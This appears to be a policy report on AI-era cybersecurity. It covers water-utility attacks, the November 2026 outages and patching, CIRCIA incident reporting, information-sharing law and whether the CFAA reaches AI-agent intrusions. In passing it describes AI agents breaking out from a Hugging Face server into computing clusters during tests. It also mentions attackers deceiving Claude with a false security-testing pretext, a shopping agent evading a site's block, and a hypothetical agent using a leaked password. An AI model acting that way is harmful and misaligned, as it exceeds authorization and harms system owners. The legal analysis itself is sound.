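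In November 2023 a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, without any known help from AI. US agencies said the group was breaking into devices of that type by exploiting default passwords and connections to the open internet. Workers switched to manual control, and the drinking water stayed safe. AI could help such a group search for exposed devices faster, or help a less skilled group learn how an unfamiliar controller works, but the attacks would still rely on default passwords and exposed connections.

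In August, St. George (2026) reported in *Cyberattacks on US water systems raise alarms, but Congress faces hurdles* that local leaders wanted Congress to strengthen protections for water systems after recent attacks, before a more serious one disrupted drinking water. Their request is close to Leiserson's second argument, and they would receive the help themselves.

In an October opinion piece, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky warned that foreign adversaries and advanced AI tools were exploiting widespread vulnerabilities in water systems. They proposed a five-part federal plan in which large utilities would build stronger defenses and smaller ones would get hands-on help, with federal support for both.

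That division partly addresses the objection about rewarding neglect, because it reserves the most direct help for the utilities least able to protect themselves. It is also more precise than a general call for the government to stand in. But scale is a problem, because the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and even one visit to each would be a large undertaking.

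## The November 2026 outages and the rush to patch

The most likely candidate for the unnamed outage in Leiserson's testimony is the nationwide ground stop of November 13, 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures for almost five hours. The House held a hearing on the ground stop on December 1, and the Senate held one on December 2, the day Leiserson testified. But the failure of Microsoft's email service on November 12 would also fit the description.

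Leiserson's other work suggests why he grouped an outage with three cyber incidents. His center runs UnDisruptable27, a project to strengthen the infrastructure that communities depend on. A town without water has much the same problem whether an attacker or a technician caused it, and the cause may not be known in the first hours. When the ground stop ended, the White House felt it necessary to say that it had no indication of a "nefarious act", according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). Some members of Congress also thought AI had contributed to November's failures without an attacker's involvement, which would make an outage relevant to the hearing.

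### The ground stop

At about 3:30 pm Eastern time on Friday, November 13, radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude flights. Departures did not resume until 8:15 pm. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely, according to the *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (Halldale, 2026). Controllers could still track planes and talk to pilots because some frequencies and radar feeds had kept working.

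The ground stop was the third nationwide one in 25 years and the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Operators canceled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause all the cancellations. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

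The trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing a new router there, a device that directs traffic between parts of a network. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House committee technicians had already tried and failed on October 21. On November 13 the router again had trouble joining the network, this time because of a flaw in the fiber optic line. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through".

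The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Bedford said the failure cascaded over a backup copper line and flooded the network with signals. Much of the network's equipment dates from when each call or radar feed had its own fixed time slot on a shared line, and the flood destabilized it. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, was also producing excess traffic. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites.

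The companies involved disagree about whose equipment was at fault. L3Harris (2026), in a statement on November 30, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fiber. It said it had asked the manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new device, replied that the device had worked exactly as configured and that the request for new software had gone to someone else. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that the FAA was replacing 20-year-old equipment from Cisco, which repeatedly refused to comment.

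The companies' accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Two devices can each work as their makers intended and still interact badly, and whoever connects them is then responsible for finding the conflict. Bedford blamed a bad installation and a bad configuration, but he also described a "design flaw" that nobody noticed until three elements coincided. The failed attempt in October had given L3Harris three weeks' warning that something was wrong at the site.

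### Email, banks and a classified network

Microsoft's outage began on November 12 and lasted almost 24 hours. It left most users of Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service, without access to their mailboxes and disrupted Teams, OneDrive and other Microsoft 365 products.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, traces the failure to a dormant Windows defect in the gateway servers that Exchange Online uses. The defect was specific to how Exchange Online had set up those servers, and three ordinary conditions exposed it. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers available, Microsoft had shifted Teams traffic onto the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Servers stopped responding, and the service automatically redistributed traffic. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a containment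 system meant to limit the damage also failed.

On November 16, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) told readers that their email wasn't lost. But four days later, Microsoft's final report acknowledged that some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

Much less is public about the other failures. Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, mentions slowdowns at banks and the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Starks gives no cause or duration for either. CNN described the NSA system as highly classified. When a reporter asked CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, about it,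 he referred the question to the Defense Department.

### What officials and lawmakers said

On November 18, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia appeared before the House Homeland Security Committee for a hearing on threats to the country. All three repeatedly said there was no evidence that malicious cyberattacks were involved in the outages. They also saw no sign that adversaries were exploiting the time organizations needed to install patches.

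*Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the officials instead pointed to routine maintenance and patching. Clayton said the rate of patching and upgrading was rising because of advances in computing and applications. Starks notes in his report on the hearing that Clayton and the other witnesses did not specify that AI had found the flaws behind the patches. Clayton also testified that the incidents were "unrelated" to one another.

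James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, disagreed. He said the outages were "not coincidences" and that everyone was "frantically patching systems" as attacks multiplied. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had made the argument most fully a day earlier. He argued that AI was finding flaws in enormous numbers of systems at once, and that the pressure to patch them all immediately was straining systems that weren't built for that pace.

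Jim Himes of Connecticut, Warner's counterpart on the House Intelligence Committee, was more careful. He said faster discovery and patching might cause more outages, but he called the current pace of patching vital. The Washington Sun reported that government and industry officials had gone further in briefings on Capitol Hill, saying that patches for AI-discovered flaws had caused the outages.

Clayton and Walkinshaw could both be right. A rise in patching could cause several otherwise unrelated outages in a week. But this explanation only works if the systems that failed had been receiving security patches.

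### How a discovery could lead to an outage

Until recently, the number of skilled people looking for vulnerabilities limited how many were found. An AI model can read far more code than those people can, and it can search many programs at once. A software maker may now receive many reports in a short time, some of them about flaws that have been in its products for years.

Publishing a patch protects the customers who install it, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new. The changes often show where the flaw was, and attackers can then exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. AI speeds up this work too, so customers have less time to install the patch.

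A careful operator normally tests a patch on a copy of its system before updating the real one at a quiet hour. If dozens of patches arrive together, the operator either works through them slowly, leaving some flaws open for weeks, or tests less. It may also install many at once, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a failure.

Rushed patches are more dangerous in old systems. A bank's payment software may rely on undocumented connections to programs whose designers retired long ago, so changing one program can break another. In *'What the hell is going on?'*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade aging systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in their software.

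The last part of this chain has a clear precedent. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and grounded flights. That failure did not require AI, but it shows how much damage a security update can do when it reaches all the computers it is meant to protect before anyone notices the fault.

### How well the explanation fits November

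The ground stop is the November outage with the most detailed public account, and the patching explanation fits it poorly. L3Harris was replacing old equipment, not repairing a newly discovered flaw. The FAA had converted 3,700 lines from copper to fiber and had 1,500 to go, and Bedford called the router replacements "ordinary course-of-business stuff". Similar accidents happened long before AI could find vulnerabilities. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) describes a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris.

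The ground stop and Warner's account both involve a fragile old system. A change at one remote site disrupted air traffic control across the country, and a badly tested security patch could have done the same.

Microsoft's outage is harder to judge. In its preliminary review, Microsoft attributed the outage partly to a software fix for its gateways, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). If that fix closed a security flaw that an AI model had found, AI would have contributed indirectly to the outage. The planned maintenance could also have included patching. But the fix had begun rolling out more than three months before the outage without causing visible trouble, so it seems unlikely that it failed because someone skipped a week of testing. A test would have caught the defect only if it had reproduced the same combination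 of heavy traffic and missing servers.

No cause has been published for the outages at the banks and the NSA, so the patching explanation for them rests on the officials' general testimony and the briefings that The Washington Sun described. The briefings deserve some weight because the people giving them may have known about patches they couldn't discuss in public. But they are secondhand, and if they were also meant to explain the ground stop, the later evidence contradicts them.

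Warner and Walkinshaw spoke on November 17 and 18, before Microsoft published its final report and about two weeks before Bedford gave Congress his detailed explanation. They were reasoning from a cluster of failures and a known rise in patching, which was sensible at that point but didn't establish a cause. Rushed patching of AI-discovered flaws may well have contributed to some of the outages, but neither of the two with a published cause is a clear example.

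If Warner is right, outages that follow security patches should become more common as the number of patches grows. Testing this would take a record of such failures over a year or two, because one bad week can't show a trend.

### When to install a patch

Rushed patching may explain little of what happened in November, but it can cause outages even when no one acts foolishly. An example with invented numbers shows how.

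Suppose a bank receives a patch for a serious flaw in its payment system. If it installs the patch tonight without testing, there is a 3 percent chance of a day-long outage. A week of testing would cut that chance to 0.5 percent but leave the flaw unpatched for seven days. An outage would cost the bank $2 million, and a break-in would cost $20 million.

Suppose first that attackers are slow, so that each day with the flaw open brings a 1 in 5,000 chance of a break-in. Installing the patch tonight has an expected cost of $60,000, which is 3 percent of $2 million. Waiting a week to test it has an expected cost of about $38,000, with $28,000 from the risk of a break-in and $10,000 from the remaining risk of an outage, so the bank should test.

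Now suppose AI helps attackers work ten times faster, and the daily chance rises to 1 in 500. Waiting then costs about $290,000, so the bank should install the patch tonight. With these numbers, patching tonight is the better choice once the daily risk exceeds roughly 1 in 2,800.

| Illustrative case | Install tonight | Test for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Slow attackers, $2 million outage | $60,000 | $38,000 |
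| Fast attackers, $2 million outage | $60,000 | $290,000 |
| Fast attackers, $20 million outage | $600,000 | $380,000 |

In the last case, an outage does as much harm as a break-in, and testing is again the better choice even though attackers are fast. Air traffic control may be closer to this case than to the bank's, because an outage there strands people across the country. Passengers and airlines bear much of that harm, so an operator that counts only its own losses will tend to test too little. It may also patch too slowly, since customers bear much of the harm from a break-in too.

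The number of patches matters as much as the speed of attackers. If the bank installs 30 untested patches in a month, each with an independent 3 percent chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is about 60 percent. With a week of testing for each patch, it would be about 14 percent. The bank could make the right decision on every patch and still have an outage that month, which is close to what Himes described.

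Waiting to patch can lead to enormous losses. In 2017, attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax about two months after a patch for the flaw they used became available, and they took data on about 147 million people. Equifax had failed to install the patch on the system the attackers found; the delay wasn't for testing.

### Proposed remedies

Andersen's answer to the outages was resilience, the ability to keep a service running or restore it quickly when something fails. On November 17, he said systems should be able to withstand an IT outage, a bad patch, a botched modernization or a malicious attack. He said the cause mattered less than the outcome, because people care about clean water and groceries on the shelves. He suggested that talk of a "vulnpocalypse", a nickname for the flood of AI-discovered flaws, had pushed aside the older idea of resilience.

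His advice suits the November outages better than any remedy aimed only at patching. In both the FAA's and Microsoft's systems, a fault that should have stayed small spread. At the FAA, the flood traveled over a backup line, and controllers reported trouble on both their primary and backup connections. A backup is much less useful when the same fault can reach it. More separation between parts of a network would help against a bad router, a bad patch or an intruder.

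Resilience, however, is slow and expensive to build into old systems. After the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for $50 billion for the FAA, almost twice the earlier figure, but MPR News reports that several key lawmakers thought Congress might not approve all of it. Replacing the old network also requires many more changes to it, any of which could go wrong. L3Harris and the FAA suspended installation of the new routers on November 17. This was prudent while the cause was uncertain, but a long pause would keep the FAA dependent on copper lines that L3Harris calls "increasingly unsupportable".

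Other measures are cheaper. The FAA switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones. Operators can sometimes turn off a vulnerable feature in the same way until they have tested the patch. They can also install a patch on a few machines first and stop if those machines fail, which is a compromise between installing it everywhere immediately and waiting a week. Faster detection would shorten an outage regardless of its cause. Duffy faulted L3Harris for being slow to locate the source of the flood, and the company has since promised to invest in monitoring.

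Advance notice of major upgrades would also help. If airlines had known that L3Harris was about to retry a failed installation on a Friday afternoon, they could have asked it to wait for a quieter time or had extra staff ready. Security agencies could check a list of planned work before looking for a foreign attacker. Notice suits a router replacement, which the operator can schedule weeks ahead. It is riskier for an urgent security patch, because if a bank announces when it will repair its payment system, attackers learn how long they have to exploit the flaw.

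## Incident reporting by victims and the unfinished federal rule

For most private companies in the United States, reporting a break-in to CISA is still voluntary, which is why Nick Leiserson complained of a "soda straw" view of incidents in the private sector. White reports that Leiserson pressed for CIRCIA and also joined the calls for additional reporting measures, because gaps in the current requirements could keep regulators from identifying and responding to threats. White does not say what the additional measures would be.

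The main objection to Leiserson's position is the burden of overlapping federal cybersecurity rules. He testified to a Senate committee about that burden and the need to harmonize the rules in June 2024, when he worked at the White House.

The case for reporting is that an agency can learn from many victims what none of them could learn alone. An agency with 20 reports from the same week may notice that the intruders all used the same flaw, and can warn everyone else who has it. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". AI agents make such warnings more valuable, since an attacker can aim the same technique at many targets at once, but they also leave less time to issue warnings. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to control of several computing clusters, so a report filed three days later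 helps only future victims.

### What CIRCIA requires

The 2022 law itself sets the deadlines: a covered organization must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The 72 hours start when the victim forms that belief, even if the intruder got in months earlier or the investigation is unfinished. The first report can therefore be incomplete, and the victim must update it when substantially new information emerges.

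The law left CISA to decide who must report and which incidents count. CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would apply to the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, including energy, water, health care, finance and information technology. An organization in one of these sectors would have to report if it exceeded the federal size limit for a small business in its industry. Smaller organizations would also have to report if they met a test specific to their sector. For a drinking water system, the test is serving more than 3,300 people. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations.

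Only a "substantial" incident would trigger a report, and CISA proposed four ways for an incident to qualify:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the victim's systems
- a serious effect on the safety or resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business or services
- unauthorized access that came through a supplier, such as a cloud provider or a software maker

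A phishing email that an employee deletes would not count. The law also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner, such as a security test a bank commissions on its own network. An intrusion by an AI model during a developer's test would not fit this exclusion, because the developer does not own the system the model broke into.

Victims often keep quiet because they fear lawsuits and regulators, so Congress protected the reports. Nobody can sue a company for filing one, and plaintiffs cannot use the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. The public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. Regulators generally may not punish a company using information they got only from its report. Customers can still sue over the breach itself and prove the facts with other evidence.

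CIRCIA's penalties are mild, and the law sets no fine for a late report. If CISA suspects that an organization has failed to report, it can ask for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, and if the organization ignores that, the Justice Department can go to court. A judge can then punish continued refusal as contempt. Information that CISA obtains by subpoena loses the protections described above, which gives a hesitant company some reason to report before it receives one.

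### From the 2022 law to the White House

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns raised by two earlier attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used software. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led the company to shut down a major fuel line. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added to the urgency.

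The law gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published the proposal slightly late, in April 2024, and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many commenters had urged CISA to narrow the rule, make it less burdensome and align it with other agencies' reporting requirements. SC Media adds that a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, caused scheduling problems. By July 2026, CISA was aiming to finish the rule in September.

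It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1. The law firm Wiley told its clients in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the review gave them a last chance to make their case. The rule was still pending on November 10, and Leiserson was still pressing for it on December 2. Such reviews normally last up to 90 days, so this one would end by December 30 unless the White House extends it. A rule this costly generally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, so companies are unlikely to have to file reports before about March 2027, five years after the law passed.

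The deadlines probably won't change in the review, because the law sets them. CISA can still narrow its own definitions in response to the comments, so the final rule may have a narrower scope than the 2024 proposal. For now, any claim about whether CIRCIA covers a particular company is based on that proposal.

### Other reporting duties

Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. That is nearly right, but the Transportation Security Administration has also required some pipeline and rail operators to report to CISA since 2021, through directives that it has to renew.

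Many victims have other reporting duties. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted a rule for companies with listed shares. A company must publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The attorney general can let a company postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety.

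This rule serves investors and gives defenders little useful information. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response. Another company may learn from the disclosure that an intrusion cost $30 million, but not how the intruder got in.

Reporting deadlines vary widely by sector. Banks must tell their federal regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours, while a hospital has up to 60 days to notify patients of a breach of their health records. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that upcoming rules will require federal contractors to report breaches within 72 hours. The rules concern "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive government data that is not secret.

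All 50 states also have breach notification laws, which protect people whose personal data has been taken, such as a name together with a Social Security number. Some states set a 30-day deadline, others allow 45 or 60 days, and many simply require notice without unreasonable delay. These laws usually don't cover an attack that shuts down a factory but takes no personal data.

### An example with two victims

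Suppose an attacker's AI agent breaks into two organizations, and staff at both realize it at 9 am on a Monday. One is a town-owned water utility that serves 8,000 people. The agent has changed the settings for a treatment chemical, and operators switch to manual control. The other is a large, publicly traded software company, where the agent has copied source code and the personal data of customers in several states. The company decides on Thursday that the breach is material, and at noon on Friday it pays a ransom.

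| Report | Water utility | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| To CISA, current law | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| To CISA, 2024 proposal | Thursday, 9 am | Thursday, 9 am |
| To CISA on the ransom, 2024 proposal | None (paid nothing) | Saturday, noon |
| To investors, SEC rule | None (not listed) | Wednesday of the next week |
| To customers, if water may be unsafe | Tuesday, 9 am | None |
| To people whose data the agent copied | None (no data copied) | About 30 days in the strictest states |

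Today the utility has no general federal duty to report the intrusion. Its one urgent federal duty comes from drinking water law, which requires it to warn customers and consult its state regulator within 24 hours if the change in treatment could make people sick. If operators caught the change in time, the utility may not have to tell the federal government anything, and other utilities with the same equipment may never hear about the intrusion. Some states fill part of this gap. New York, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires local governments to report cyber incidents to the state within 72 hours.

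On paper, CIRCIA would close the gap for this utility. But CISA could not enforce the duty to report with a subpoena, because the law exempts state and local governments from subpoenas. If the utility served 2,500 people instead of 8,000, the proposed rule would not cover it. Roughly four in five community water systems in the United States serve 3,300 people or fewer. These systems have the least money for security. Leiserson says the government must support such organizations, but the proposed rule would leave most of them out. They could still report voluntarily, but a utility with no security staff may not know that it can or why it should.

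The software company has more duties now, so its customers, investors and perhaps some state attorneys general will hear about the breach, but CISA may learn of it only from the news. The SEC duty also depends on the company's judgment. If managers had decided that the stolen code wouldn't matter to investors, the company could have said nothing to the market. Under CIRCIA, the company would have to report to CISA by Thursday whether or not the incident mattered to investors, probably with technical details. If the agent had then used the company's software to enter its customers' systems, covered customers would have to report too, because their intrusions came through a supplier.

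### Recording the use of AI

These duties apply whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. That is sensible, since a poisoned water supply is equally urgent in both cases. But as a result, Congress may not be able to learn from the reports how common AI-enabled cyber incidents are.

CISA introduced a new voluntary reporting form on November 9, 2026. It asks filers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider. Mascellino's account of the form mentions no question about AI. Filers also use ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, to describe what they observed. Since 2024, ATT&CK has had an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, so a knowledgeable filer could use that entry to report AI involvement. CISA did not say whether it would use the same form under CIRCIA.

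The 2024 CIRCIA proposal has no separate question on AI. It would require victims to report the attacker's methods, a copy of any malicious software and whatever they know about who was responsible. A victim that suspected an AI agent could say so in its description, but analysts would have to search thousands of descriptions to find it. The SEC's rule and the typical state breach notice do not call for this information.

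Adding a question about AI use would take little effort, but reliable answers would be difficult to get because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. A useful form would let filers answer "suspected" or "unknown" and explain the basis for their answer. The total number of AI-enabled incidents reported would still be a rough minimum, but it would be an improvement on the present, when GAO has to take its examples from industry reporting.

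### The 2015 law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the law on reporting incidents to the government, governs much of how companies warn each other about threats. It protects companies that voluntarily exchange threat information with each other or with the government. This information might include the internet address an attacker used, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or a description of a new technique. A company is protected from lawsuits over the sharing if it follows the law's conditions, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Competitors also get an exemption from antitrust law so that they can share information about attackers.

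The law matters for AI-enabled incidents because the evidence is often spread across several companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they were investigating the same intruder only when they compared stolen credentials. A developer that catches someone using its model to attack banks has information the banks need, and the banks may have information that would help it find other accounts.

The law's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and its protections lapsed for about six weeks that fall. Congress has since renewed it for short periods. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest renewal lasts until December 11, 2026, nine days after the hearing. Companies can still share information during a lapse, but without the law's protections, their lawyers have good reason to delay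 it.

On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defense policy bill. They argued that AI systems were "collapsing the window between the discovery of a weakness and its use", so defenders had to share information faster. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill includes the renewal and the Senate version does not. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, will support a long extension only if it comes with limits on the cybersecurity agency CISA, which he says threatened free speech. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration want an extension without conditions. Few people in this dispute object to the sharing itself, so companies face repeated uncertainty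 because of a disagreement about CISA.

CIRCIA's protections have no expiration date, so a lapse of the 2015 law would not affect them. But they cover only what a victim tells CISA. If the 2015 law expired and CIRCIA took effect, a company could find it legally safer to report an attack to the government than to warn a competitor who might be the attacker's next target.

### Objections to the rule

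Companies complain most about duplicate filings, which are often prepared by the same people who are trying to expel the intruder. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a post by a consultancy that works with utilities, notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Participants in a recent GAO panel made the same complaint. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal incident reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies.

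National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the president's main adviser on cybersecurity, answered in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Under the law, a company that has already reported an incident to another agency need not report it again to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement and the other report contains substantially similar information on a substantially similar timetable.

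That mechanism will help some companies much more than others. A contractor that must already report to another agency within 72 hours is a likely candidate. A hospital's health privacy notice is due in 60 days, so it cannot replace a report due in three. Paubox, which sells email security to health care providers, already advises them to plan for both deadlines. The SEC's public disclosure has a different purpose and too little technical content to replace a CIRCIA report. The water utility in the example has no existing federal incident report to duplicate, so the objection has little force there.

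Cost is a weaker objection, at least on CISA's figures. In 2024 the agency estimated that the rule would cost industry $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion over 11 years. Industry's share comes to about $4,400 for each covered organization, or $400 a year. A small victim that needs to hire a lawyer during an attack could pay more than this average, but most organizations would file rarely or never. Information that prevents one large ransomware attack could save tens of millions of dollars.

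The more serious doubt is whether CISA can use the reports it receives. It expected about 210,000 over the period of its estimate, or roughly 70 a day if that period was eight years, and a warning has to go out quickly to be much use. CISA made that estimate before it lost about a third of its staff. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that the agency was close to hiring for many of the open positions, but new analysts need time to learn the work. More structured answers, such as those on the November form, should help software sort reports and find related ones. A narrower rule would also mean fewer reports to process, but it would leave out victims whose reports might have revealed a pattern.

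CISA also has to protect the reports. Together they would describe weaknesses, some not yet repaired, at thousands of important organizations, and would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. In January 2024 intruders already got into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants, though CISA found no evidence that they took any of it.

The test intrusions exposed a problem that better staffing and security would not solve. CIRCIA's deadline begins when the victim believes an incident has occurred, and most of the victims apparently didn't know. Hugging Face noticed, but it published its own account within days, so a CIRCIA report would have reached CISA only slightly sooner. In the other cases, the AI developer or its contractor learned of the break-in first, which is one reason Morgan Plummer wants developers to report serious incidents themselves.

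## Whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act reaches an AI agent's hack

The three kinds of law Burlison asked about all require intent, which leaves a gap when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, theft an intent to take someone else's property, and the CFAA an intent to get into a computer. An AI agent has no intent that a court recognizes, and in the test intrusions no person seems to have had the required intent either. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

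### The offenses and their mental elements

The CFAA is section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020), a guide for Congress, groups the conduct that the act prohibits into seven categories. Three of them (misusing national security secrets, trafficking in passwords, and extortion) matter little here. The table lists the other four, with the damage category split into its three offenses.

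| Offense | What the defendant does | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information, (a)(2) | Obtains information by access without authorization or beyond it | "intentionally accesses" |
| Entering a federal computer, (a)(3) | Gets into a nonpublic government computer without authorization | "intentionally" |
| Computer fraud, (a)(4) | Uses unauthorized access to further a fraud and obtain something of value | "knowingly and with intent to defraud" |
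| Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program or command that damages a computer | "knowingly causes the transmission" and "intentionally causes damage" |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Enters without authorization and causes damage | "intentionally accesses" and "recklessly causes damage" |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Enters without authorization and causes damage and loss | "intentionally accesses", with no mental element for the harm |

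Most of these offenses require a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer on the internet. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, so deleting records counts as damage but copying them usually does not.

In 1986, Congress raised the standard for the offense of taking information from "knowingly" to "intentionally". According to the Senate report on the change, Congress wanted to punish deliberate break-ins rather than "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes similar Justice Department guidance, which says prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized".

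### What counts as authorization

The leading case on authorization is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, which the CFAA defines as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

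The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3. It held that people exceed their authorized access when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren could open the license plate records, so opening them for a bad reason was not a crime under the CFAA. The Court called this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and applied it to access without authorization too. It did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password check, can put a computer or its files off limits, or whether a contract or written policy can too.

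An AI agent that uses a stolen password or exploits a vulnerability has gone through a closed gate on either view, but one that only ignores a website's terms of service may not have. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes a browser with a built-in AI agent, falls between these cases. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agent off the store and tried to block it. Perplexity let customers keep using the agent to shop there and avoided the block by not identifying the agent to Amazon's site. A trial court ordered Perplexity to stop, but in August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that order.

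According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the appeals court said that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA, which leaves open which person. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that this may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other company's servers. That distinction could hurt developers when an intrusion happens during a test, because no customer's device is involved. But Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that the Amazon case concerned agents working for human users, and reports law firms' view that no court has yet considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion by itself.

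### When a criminal directs the agent

Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's payroll system and copy the employees' bank details. The agent finds a vulnerability, gets in and delivers the file. The hospital did not authorize the access, the system is a protected computer, and the agent obtained information from it. The thief intended all of this, so the prosecution has every element of the offense of taking information, and probably of computer fraud too.

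The thief cannot escape liability by having an agent do the work, because another federal law, section 2 of title 18, treats anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" as if that person had done it directly. Letting the agent choose the hospital makes little difference, since the thief still wants it to enter a computer without permission. The Chinese-sponsored attackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, but that lie would not help them in court. If anything, it is evidence that they knew they had no permission.

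The law is adequate for cases like this, and Burlison is right to be skeptical of new legislation here. The difficulty is finding the thief and proving who gave the instructions, especially when the thief is abroad.

Just Security distinguishes people who commit a crime themselves from those who assist, encourage or conspire with them. An accomplice must generally intend to help the crime succeed. The developer of the thief's AI agent does not meet that standard by selling a general-purpose model to millions of customers, including the thief, even if its safeguards were poor.

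### When a user gives the agent an innocent task

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to find the lowest wholesale price for a brand of kettle. The agent reaches a supplier's login page, finds a leaked password online and uses it to download the supplier's private price list. More generally, Alston & Bird (2026) write that a rogue agent need not have malicious intent and may simply pursue its goal by methods that exceed its authorized scope.

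The agent obtained information from the supplier's protected computer, which it was not authorized to access. The prosecution of the shop owner still fails because the offense requires that the owner "intentionally accesses" the computer, and the owner expected the agent to read public web pages. The damage offenses do not help the prosecutor either. If the agent also deleted the supplier's access logs, that would be damage, but the reckless damage offense still requires the owner to have intended the access. The offense of sending harmful code does not require access, but it does require an intent to damage.

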